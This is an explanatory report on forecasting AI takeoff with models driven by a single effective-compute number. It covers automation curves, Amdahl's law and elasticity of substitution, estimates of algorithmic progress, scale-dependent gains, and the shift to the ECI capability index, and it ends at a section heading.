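# Forecasting AI automation and takeoff with a single effective-compute number

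## What a one-number takeoff model is

A one-number takeoff model treats progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as the growth of a single quantity, usually effective compute, and assigns each kind of work the level at which AI becomes able to do it. Forecasters build these models to estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that can do some human work and AI that can do all of it. A ten-year takeoff would give governments and firms enough warning to watch partial automation happen and adjust to it, while a takeoff of a few months would leave almost no time between the first large effects and the point where AI could replace all human mental labour.

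Most of these models draw on a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human skills form a landscape in which arithmetic and chess lie low and science and art lie high, and AI is a tide rising over it. Machines can do whatever is under water. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses this picture to explain its model. The water level corresponds to effective compute, the height of each spot corresponds to a task's threshold, and the automation curve gives the share of the land under water at each level. This report calls these models "one-number" because they assume the water level is the same everywhere.

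### The terms

Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that computers carry out. Developers use compute once to train an AI system and again every time they run it. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If, as in one of Davidson's illustrations, one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 10²⁶ in 2020 units. Physical compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of spending, operations per dollar and software efficiency. Davidson found massive uncertainty in the historical data on software efficiency growth.

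A task threshold is the amount of effective compute at which AI becomes able to do a given task. The automation curve combines these thresholds into a function that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² operations and all of them at 10³⁶, both in 2020 units. The ratio between the two is the effective FLOP gap, here a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He thought anything from about one to about eight OOMs was plausible. This very wide range matters because, when he varied his inputs one at a time, the gap affected takeoff speed more than any other input except the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.

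Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so part of a plumber's work counts. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from the engineering and reorganisation involved, and could finish that work within a year if they made it a priority. AI can *automate* the task only if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people now doing it.

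Takeoff speed here means the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, so a faster takeoff has a smaller number. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and by 50% the economy might already have changed beyond recognition. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom instead measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Takeoff speed could also be measured as the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year.

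All of this concerns what AI *could* do. Davidson's shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which is about what AI does in practice. He guessed that capability would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%. If AI does what its developers intend, he guessed that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers resist replacement and people are cautious about handing over decisions.

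### The feedback loop

If effective compute grew at a steady rate, the forecast would be the growth still needed divided by the growth per year. For example, growing by four orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years. Davidson began with this calculation. A takeoff model adds the effect of AI on its own progress.

The model describes a feedback loop that begins with investment. Companies buy chips and hire researchers, which raises the effective compute in the largest training run. As effective compute passes the thresholds for more tasks, AI takes over those tasks. This automation raises output in the wider economy. In laboratories, it speeds up research on algorithms and chips, so each dollar buys more effective compute. Higher output leaves more money to invest, and the visible usefulness of AI gives people a reason to invest it in more AI, so the loop repeats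 from a higher level.

Davidson's model uses rough numbers for each step. Investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and spending grows faster from then on. In the shorter post, he guessed that by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the general economy, it will have automated at least 20% of the cognitive work in AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.3. If the share in AI research has reached 40% by then, the factor is about 1.8. These speedups compound. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff in the full simulation lasted about twelve years without the effects of automation and about five with them. When he ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the median fell to about three years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from under one year to over ten. These are judgments from 2023, when he estimated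 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

The models differ in how AI progress leads to further AI progress. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model of the whole economy from a research group that studies AI trends, measures research input in money. In this model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms by making the economy richer, which enlarges the research budget. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why that route alone can be powerful. Once AI can stand in for workers, investment can increase labour just as it increases machinery, and each increase helps to pay for the next.

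Thomas Kwa's model for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR does nearly the reverse. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes the growth of chips and human staff as outside inputs. Its only feedback loop is in software, where automated research improves algorithms and better algorithms automate more research. Two of these models can therefore give different forecasts even if they use the same automation curve.

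### Why the remaining tasks hold back the whole

Automating part of a job speeds up the rest by freeing people to work on it. Suppose a project consists of 100 equal tasks, all of them necessary. AI takes over 50 and does them almost instantly and for almost no money. The people who did those tasks move to the other 50, each of which now gets twice as much labour, so the project runs twice as fast. If AI takes over 90 tasks, everyone works on the last ten and the project runs 10 times as fast. If it takes over 99, the project runs 100 times as fast.

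Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, automating a share *f* of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). METR's model uses this formula directly. Automating the first half of the tasks doubles the speed, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by a further ten. A forecast of very rapid progress therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the automation curve, where experience is most limited.

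The example assumes that people can move between tasks. *GATE* has an alternative setting in which workers stay with the task they know. If every task is strictly necessary and nobody moves, automating half of the project doesn't speed it up, because the other half continues at its old pace.

It also assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing too little of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the example. A laboratory with a thousand times more code but no more judgment about which experiments to run gets nothing from the extra code. Between zero and one, doing more of one task partly makes up for doing too little of another, but lagging tasks still limit total output. At one or above, enough AI labour on half of the tasks could raise output without limit. Takeoff models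 generally set the elasticity between tasks below one. Economists call it a Baumol effect when tasks that resist improvement hold back an economy in this way. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that such effects can keep growth limited even when automation is nearly complete.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. If AI labour on those tasks is unlimited and people can move to the rest, research output is at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people would produce alone. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. The table gives this ceiling for three values of the elasticity σ.

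| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The right-hand column corresponds to Davidson's best guess. He explains the 8 in its first row by saying that output doubles because people concentrate on the half that remains, and can rise up to fourfold again because abundant work on the automated half partly makes up for scarcity on the other. The middle column corresponds to the value that, according to METR, the AI Futures Model (described below) uses by default. At 99%, the columns differ so much that the choice of elasticity determines much of the answer, even if the forecaster has little evidence for that choice.

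These are upper limits, and actual output depends on how many copies of the AI the available compute can run. Davidson also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they need equipment. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold without additional machinery. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computers used to run experiments.

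### Where the models came from

Moravec argued in a 1976 manuscript, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, that computing power mattered a great deal to machine intelligence, and he later estimated how much a machine would need by comparing computers with the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy turned that idea into a forecast. It combined a probability distribution for the compute needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, a steady rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and a projection of how large training runs would become. In this model, human-level AI arrives when training runs become large enough to meet the falling requirement. The model had only this one threshold, so it did not forecast when AI could do a fifth of human work.

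Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that earlier stage. His Full Takeoff Model has thresholds from 20% to 100%. Its hardware and software progress respond to spending and automation, whereas Cotra's model used fixed trends. With Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, he got a median date of 2043 for human-level AI, compared with 2053 from the older model.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh arrive at the same structure by asking what happens to wages. They break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They suggest that the natural measure of complexity is the compute a machine needs to carry out the task. A single automation index rises exponentially, and machines can do every task below it. If there is a most complex task, the index reaches it in finite time and wages collapse. If complexity has no upper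 limit, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever provided enough of the work consists of extremely complex tasks. Their baseline assumes the index's rise rather than explaining it, so this is a one-number model of automation without the feedback loop.

*GATE* followed in March 2025. It combined Davidson's automation curve with a standard model of economic growth, in which an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, machinery, chips and research to make households as well off as possible over time. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, covers only the automation of AI research and adds research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments, as a separate ability from coding. It is only partly a one-number model, and has 33 parameters by METR's count. Kwa wrote a simpler model as a check on it. His has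 eight parameters, and its automated share depends only on compute multiplied by software efficiency. His model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

### Three claims in one phrase

People often say that these models make AI progress "one-dimensional", which can mean at least three things. *GATE* mentions a single dimension under two headings in its list of limitations, one for algorithms and one for tasks, and makes a third simplification of the same kind in its equation for running costs.

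One claim is that the inputs, hardware and all algorithmic progress, combine into a single quantity, so a tenfold gain from algorithms has the same effect as ten times as many chips. Epoch AI concedes that this overlooks the difference between improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and breakthroughs that open up new ones. It also cites work suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, so more chips might bring little at a scale where better algorithms still helped. Suppose someone invents a new type of network that can do work no earlier system could, yet saves hardly any compute on old tasks. Tasks might still fall in a single order of difficulty, but a conversion rate between algorithms and chips fitted to the old tasks would miss most of what the invention achieved.

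A one-number model assumes that tasks fall in a single order of difficulty for machines, so a system that can do a harder task can do every easier one. This order can differ from the order for people. Korinek and Suh point out that adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation and a human brain perhaps the equivalent of billions, while vision feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation. An AI that is brilliant at something people find hard and poor at something they find easy is therefore consistent with the assumption. A counterexample would need two AI systems, each able to do a task that the other cannot. This could happen even if effective compute measured the inputs perfectly. For example, two companies might use equal amounts of it, one training mostly on program code and the other mostly on recordings of robots, and end up with systems whose abilities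 only partly overlap.

A forecaster can also unintentionally assume a single order of tasks through the evidence used to estimate the size of the gap. Comparisons between chimpanzees and humans, or between brain size and IQ scores, suggest that a modest increase in scale might take AI from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's post notes that such comparisons put intelligence on a single scale and ignore AI's large advantages at particular tasks, such as those that reward memorised information or have easily checked answers. Those advantages could let AI automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest, which would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

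In the strict sense, the one-number assumption is that a single quantity determines which tasks AI can do, and that tasks become automatable in one fixed order. Many models also assume that this quantity determines how much compute AI needs to do the work. In *GATE*, a task's place in the order determines both how much training it requires and the minimum compute needed to perform it. METR's model assumes that training efficiency and running efficiency improve at the same rate.

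That claim can be wrong even if the other two are right. Engineers might shrink a system so that it runs at a tenth of the cost but can do nothing new. The automated share would then stay the same while the supply of AI labour grew tenfold. Or a system might need so many attempts to complete a task that a person remains cheaper, so AI has passed the threshold but nobody automates the task. Davidson could treat running costs as a minor matter because his best guesses implied enough compute to run roughly ten trillion copies of the first AI able to do everything.

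Tadepalli's model gives equal standing to the share of research tasks AI can do and the output per unit of compute on those tasks. One level of technology drives both, but each responds at its own rate. If only the output per unit of compute improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, while growth in the share of tasks alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more work. Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" in another sense, for the amount of research labour that AI systems supply when they run.

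## Measuring effective compute

Forecasters can count physical compute if they have a developer's records, but they have to infer software efficiency from what AI systems can do. They pick a level of performance and divide the compute older algorithms needed to reach it by the compute newer ones need. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, and they multiply physical compute by it to get effective compute. If last year's algorithms needed 10²⁵ operations to reach an exam score and this year's need 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is five.

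Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Epoch AI uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to estimate roughly how much more compute GPT-3's training methods would have needed to reach the same score. Measured by MMLU scores, the gain is two to five times a year.

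### The linear form

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the single exam with a combined scale. They took 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) and fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On their scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute by a straight line:

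capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log(compute), and *b* covers everything that makes a system better at the same compute. Suppose better algorithms raise *b* by Δ*b* and leave *k* unchanged. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise log(compute) by Δ*b*/*k*, which means multiplying compute by e^(Δ*b*/*k*). This multiplier is the same for training runs of any size.

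If progress changes *k*, the old and new lines are no longer parallel. The gain then depends on the size of the run, so no single multiplier fits every run. A one-number model therefore works only if progress raises *b* without changing *k*. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that *k* may have changed, but they had too little data to test this and assumed that it had not.

Estimating *k* required AI models that shared algorithms and data but differed in compute. Three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough public scores, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

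The families give different values of *k*, and the forecast is sensitive to *k*. In the table below, the values of *k* and the yearly gains come from Ho and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The last column assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year and that AI doesn't speed up its own progress. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude.

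| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly software gain | Effective compute of GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | Years to grow by four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | about 190× | 3.3 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | about 340× | 3.1 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6× | about 520× | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | about 6,300× | 2.1 |

GPT-4's capability score is the same in every row, and so is GPT-5's. Only the exchange rate between capability and compute differs, and this changes the ratio between the two models' effective compute more than thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but found no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their estimates of the yearly gain range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

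There is some evidence that *k* is stable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures performance by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, here 50%. It compares Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explains 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after correcting for how far each model's balance of size and training text is from the most efficient one. That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the line flattens somewhat at the top. But both families date from 2024 and have similar designs, so the result can't show whether a new kind of network would change the slope.

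Other estimates of the yearly gain are even further apart. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard reference, put it at about threefold. It treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date, which is false and could bias the result substantially. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels. The rate differed between levels, and the sixtyfold figure in the title is a weighted average. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and its author says the guess might change from one day to the next.

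### One advance, two benchmarks

Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given score tenfold on a mathematics benchmark and twofold on a benchmark about reading contracts. A run of 10²⁵ operations using this method has an effective compute of 10²⁶ as measured by the mathematics benchmark and 2 × 10²⁵ as measured by the contracts benchmark. Both figures are correct, but they differ by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or 1.4 years of progress if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. After three such advances, the figures for a run of the same size would be 10²⁸ and 8 × 10²⁵, more than two orders of magnitude apart.

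Averaging the two gains gives about 4.5, which is too low for tasks that resemble the mathematics and too high for tasks that resemble the contracts. Using a single multiplier can also put tasks in the wrong order, because it lowers every task's compute threshold by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. If a mathematical task needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations under the old method and a contract task needed 4 × 10²⁵, AI would have mastered the contract task first as training runs grew. Under the new method, the mathematical task needs 8 × 10²⁴ and the contract task 2 × 10²⁵, so AI would master the mathematical task first.

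A related error can arise when forecasters multiply yearly gains together. Suppose one year's advance cuts the compute needed for programming tenfold, and the next year's cuts the compute needed for image tasks tenfold, with neither affecting any other task. A forecaster who measures each advance on the benchmark of the day and multiplies the results will record a hundredfold gain, although the compute needed for any one task fell at most tenfold.

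The clearest evidence of such unequal gains comes from the price of using AI. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching a given AI model's score fell on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the model. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

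In the underlying price list, how much the price of GPT-4-level AI fell depends heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (word fragments) at its release in March 2023. Fourteen months later, at the end of May 2024, the cheapest model that matched it on GPQA Diamond cost $0.13, making it about 290 times cheaper. The cheapest match on HumanEval, a programming test, cost $0.50 (75 times cheaper), and the cheapest on MMLU cost $2.19 (about 17 times cheaper).

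These figures are prices, though, which can also fall because of competition or better chips, and they don't measure training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) priced a whole benchmark run instead of a single token, since newer models often write far more tokens per question. On that measure, prices fell only five- to tenfold a year. To reduce the effects of competition and better chips, the paper limited the sample to models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and divided out the fall in chip prices. It attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. The measured rate therefore depends on the performance level a forecaster chooses at the start, as well as on the benchmark.

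There is less evidence on training compute, but it points in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This estimate comes from GPQA and two mathematics tests, all of which have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Applying the tenfold figure to all cognitive work is therefore a guess, since nobody has published a comparable estimate for tasks such as negotiating a contract.

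### Gains that grow with compute

A gain of tenfold a year compounds to a factor of a million in six years. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The designs differ in many details, but the differences don't seem large enough to explain a millionfold gain. One explanation is that a few inventions made performance rise faster with training compute, so the gain from each kept growing as developers trained larger models.

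Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new components. They began with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. The components were:

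- the activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies (a gain of 1.17);
- the way the network encodes the position of each word (1.44);
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range (1.87 for moving this step to an earlier point in each layer);
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training (less than 1.05);
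- the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters (1.67).

These gains are modest, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made after 2017 gave a gain of 3.55x, but making all four together gave only 1.33x. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping it in exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes by itself.

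They then trained networks of many sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared a modern transformer, a transformer without the four later changes, and an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before the transformer arrived in 2017. For each, they measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. If capability means the negative logarithm of what remains, their results fit the linear form. The slope *k* is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern transformer's slope is almost 40% higher than the LSTM's, and the four later changes account for little of that difference.

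Because of that difference, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. At 2017 compute levels, the advantage comes to about 77-fold.

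The other gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gave too little to text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the rule developers call Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the first rule and then the second.

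Extending both trends to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² operations, gives a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360-fold. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer under the older rule contributes a factor of 352, switching to the better rule contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The last figure includes a factor of two, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The first two gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold.

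*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, but noted that the share could be larger if transformers made it easier to use more compute. It estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can account for all but a factor of about 6.5 of that total, and they suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small improvements might explain the rest.

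The 3,360 figure is extrapolated four to five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two large changes still account for most of the gains in all the sensitivity tests. The evidence that scale dependence exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

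The measured rate of software progress depends on the old algorithm chosen for comparison, which is a problem for forecasting. If a series of ever-larger transformers all use mixture-of-experts, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The LSTM comparison would therefore show steady progress even if nobody had invented anything during those years.

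This also means that hardware and software progress can't be cleanly separated. As compute rose historically, the 3,360-fold gain averaged about 2.1-fold a year. At a fixed 10¹⁶ operations, a 20-fold gain over the same period averages about 1.3-fold a year, and much of it would have come in one jump when the transformer appeared. If training compute stopped growing, a one-number model would still project software improving at the historical rate, even though some of that improvement came from the growth in compute.

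### Whether large gains need large experiments

Scale dependence matters most for arguments about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that scale dependence makes such an explosion harder. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. They called an advance "compute-dependent" if it helps little, or even does harm, without a great deal of compute. Three compute-independent advances together gave about a 3.5-fold gain on the small model, while the transformer's gain at large scale was 10- to 50-fold according to the literature. Josephson concluded that the biggest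 advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

Critics objected that past advances came from small experiments. The original papers on the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention (a way of saving memory when a model runs) reported training runs of around 10¹⁹ operations. One modern chip can do that in about an hour, and it is about a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. The team's experiments also had little bearing on the claim. The only compute-dependent advance they tested was multi-query attention, and they measured its effect on training loss, although its purpose is to make models more efficient to run. Even if a gain grows with scale, researchers may still be able to predict it from small experiments. OpenAI forecast aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

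The objections hold against the claim about discovery. Researchers can evidently, at least sometimes, find a large advance with little compute, and Josephson himself lists the small model and the lack of tests at several scales as limitations. But the objections don't refute the claim about measurement. Even if someone could have found the transformer on a single chip, its advantage over the LSTM was much larger in a large run than in a small one. How well researchers can predict modern, unpublished advances from small tests is an open question.

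In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers scale dependence probably right for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The scale-dependent share may even be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other papers estimate that the gain is sevenfold at 10²² operations or 20-fold at 10²⁰, and that it keeps growing. Using an earlier version of the results, which had a larger total, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path and about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations.

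This suggests that progress with fixed hardware would be slower than past rates imply, but Forethought points out that it could also be faster. If each level of compute brings a new pool of useful algorithms within reach, past rates are a poor guide in either direction, and researchers working with 10³² operations might find advances that don't exist at 10²⁷. Forethought considers the evidence for this optimistic picture mostly philosophical. It is clearer about policy, concluding that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back more software progress than people had thought. Slowing algorithmic research while training runs keep growing would also be harder, because the best algorithms would be more obvious with larger runs.

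According to an Epoch AI newsletter, takeoff models may also overstate how productive AI research is. Forecasters estimate this productivity by comparing past research effort with past software progress. If some of that progress came from larger training runs, they have credited researchers with too much, and a forecast in which automated researchers replace human ones would repeat the error. Higher estimates of yearly software progress have the opposite effect. The newsletter considers an intelligence explosion less likely than it had seemed, but still possible.

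### Data, reinforcement learning and time to think

Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "software efficiency" is a name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain, and that much of it may come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by pairing a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of training text from each year. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better text raised efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold.

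The experiment was small, and Patel and Han warn against treating it as a final judgment on model research. Performance was averaged over ten fairly easy tests, and they expect that programming or problem-solving tests would give very different numbers. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They think better recipes were valuable mainly for making larger runs possible, since training at scale can become unstable or run out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't include this benefit.

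A forecast should model data separately because data doesn't have to grow along with chips or ideas. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. A model that doesn't include data as an input can't represent that slowdown.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because it leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to reproduce abilities that a larger model already has. A laboratory training the world's most capable model has no better teacher to use, so it can't multiply its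 effective compute by thirty this way.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, is behind many of the gains since 2024. Most estimates of software progress hardly capture it, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. The gain from reinforcement learning may well depend on scale. A model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward, and Forethought notes that small models level off much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI also points to a study in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. But Forethought knows of no work that shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers does for architectures.

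Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and training compute doesn't include that. *The Price of Progress* found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. The cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If a forecaster fits *b* to the best available scores, some of the effect of this extra spending is counted as software efficiency. The automation curve then ignores the cost of the extra compute, so forecasters need separate measures of what AI can do and what it costs.

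Some advances have no finite compute-equivalent gain. The gain is how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one, and if the old algorithm levels off below the new one's performance, no amount is enough. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the gain is undefined, or informally infinite. For example, if a system can read only ten pages at a time and a task requires comparing details across five hundred, more training won't help, but a redesign that lets the system read all the pages at once might. A forecaster can leave such a task out of the measurement, which understates the advance, or enter a very large number, which implies that every other task now needs far less compute too.

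Other useful work barely affects measured effective compute. Techniques that shorten training without changing the number of operations don't alter it, and neither do methods that teach a model to follow instructions if performance is measured by how well the model predicts text.

### Replacing effective compute with ECI

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with ECI as the default measure shown on the front page of its AI Futures Model. It pointed out that effective compute itself depends on a capability measure, since "equal performance" is undefined until someone chooses a test. It added that treating training compute as a single scalar that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

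The change is smaller than it looks. The model obtains ECI from effective compute by a straight-line formula:

ECI = 161 + *s* × log₁₀(effective compute ÷ today's effective compute)

The AI Futures Project took 161 as the current score and chose *s* so that today's growth in effective compute adds 15 points a year. Each order of magnitude of effective compute therefore adds the same number of points at any scale, which again assumes a constant *k*. Relabelling the axis does not change the forecast, and the model still depends on a single quantity.

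ECI has the practical advantage of being observable. A forecaster who sets a task threshold in ECI points can check progress against benchmark results every few months without knowing how much compute a secretive company used. But the score depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also accept that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

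The uncertainty about *k* matters again when compute and software stop growing in their usual proportions. If a task's threshold is 30 points above today's best score and AI gains 15 points a year, AI reaches it in two years, whatever the split between hardware and software. But the split affects the forecast if physical compute has been growing fourfold a year and then stops. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, software contributed about 8.5 of the 15 points, and the wait becomes about three and a half years. If it improves twentyfold a year, software contributed about 10 points, and the wait is just under three years. Both estimates assume that software progress continues at the same pace without larger training runs. If part of that progress came from the growth in compute, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests, the wait is longer in both cases.

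## Turning effective compute into a share of automated tasks

The automation curve relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can automate. So far, people have observed only the lower part of the curve, so forecasters fill in the rest with a formula and a few anchor points.

Published models use different formulas. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* cover the whole economy, and in both, AI can do every task once effective compute reaches a certain level. The AI Futures Model uses an S-shaped curve for coding in AI research, and this curve also reaches 100%. METR's model uses an S-shaped curve for AI research as a whole that approaches 100% without reaching it.

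To compare the curves, suppose AI needs an effective compute of 10³⁶ operations to do every cognitive task, and the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, so AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³². What share of tasks can it do at 10³⁴?

### What the percentage counts

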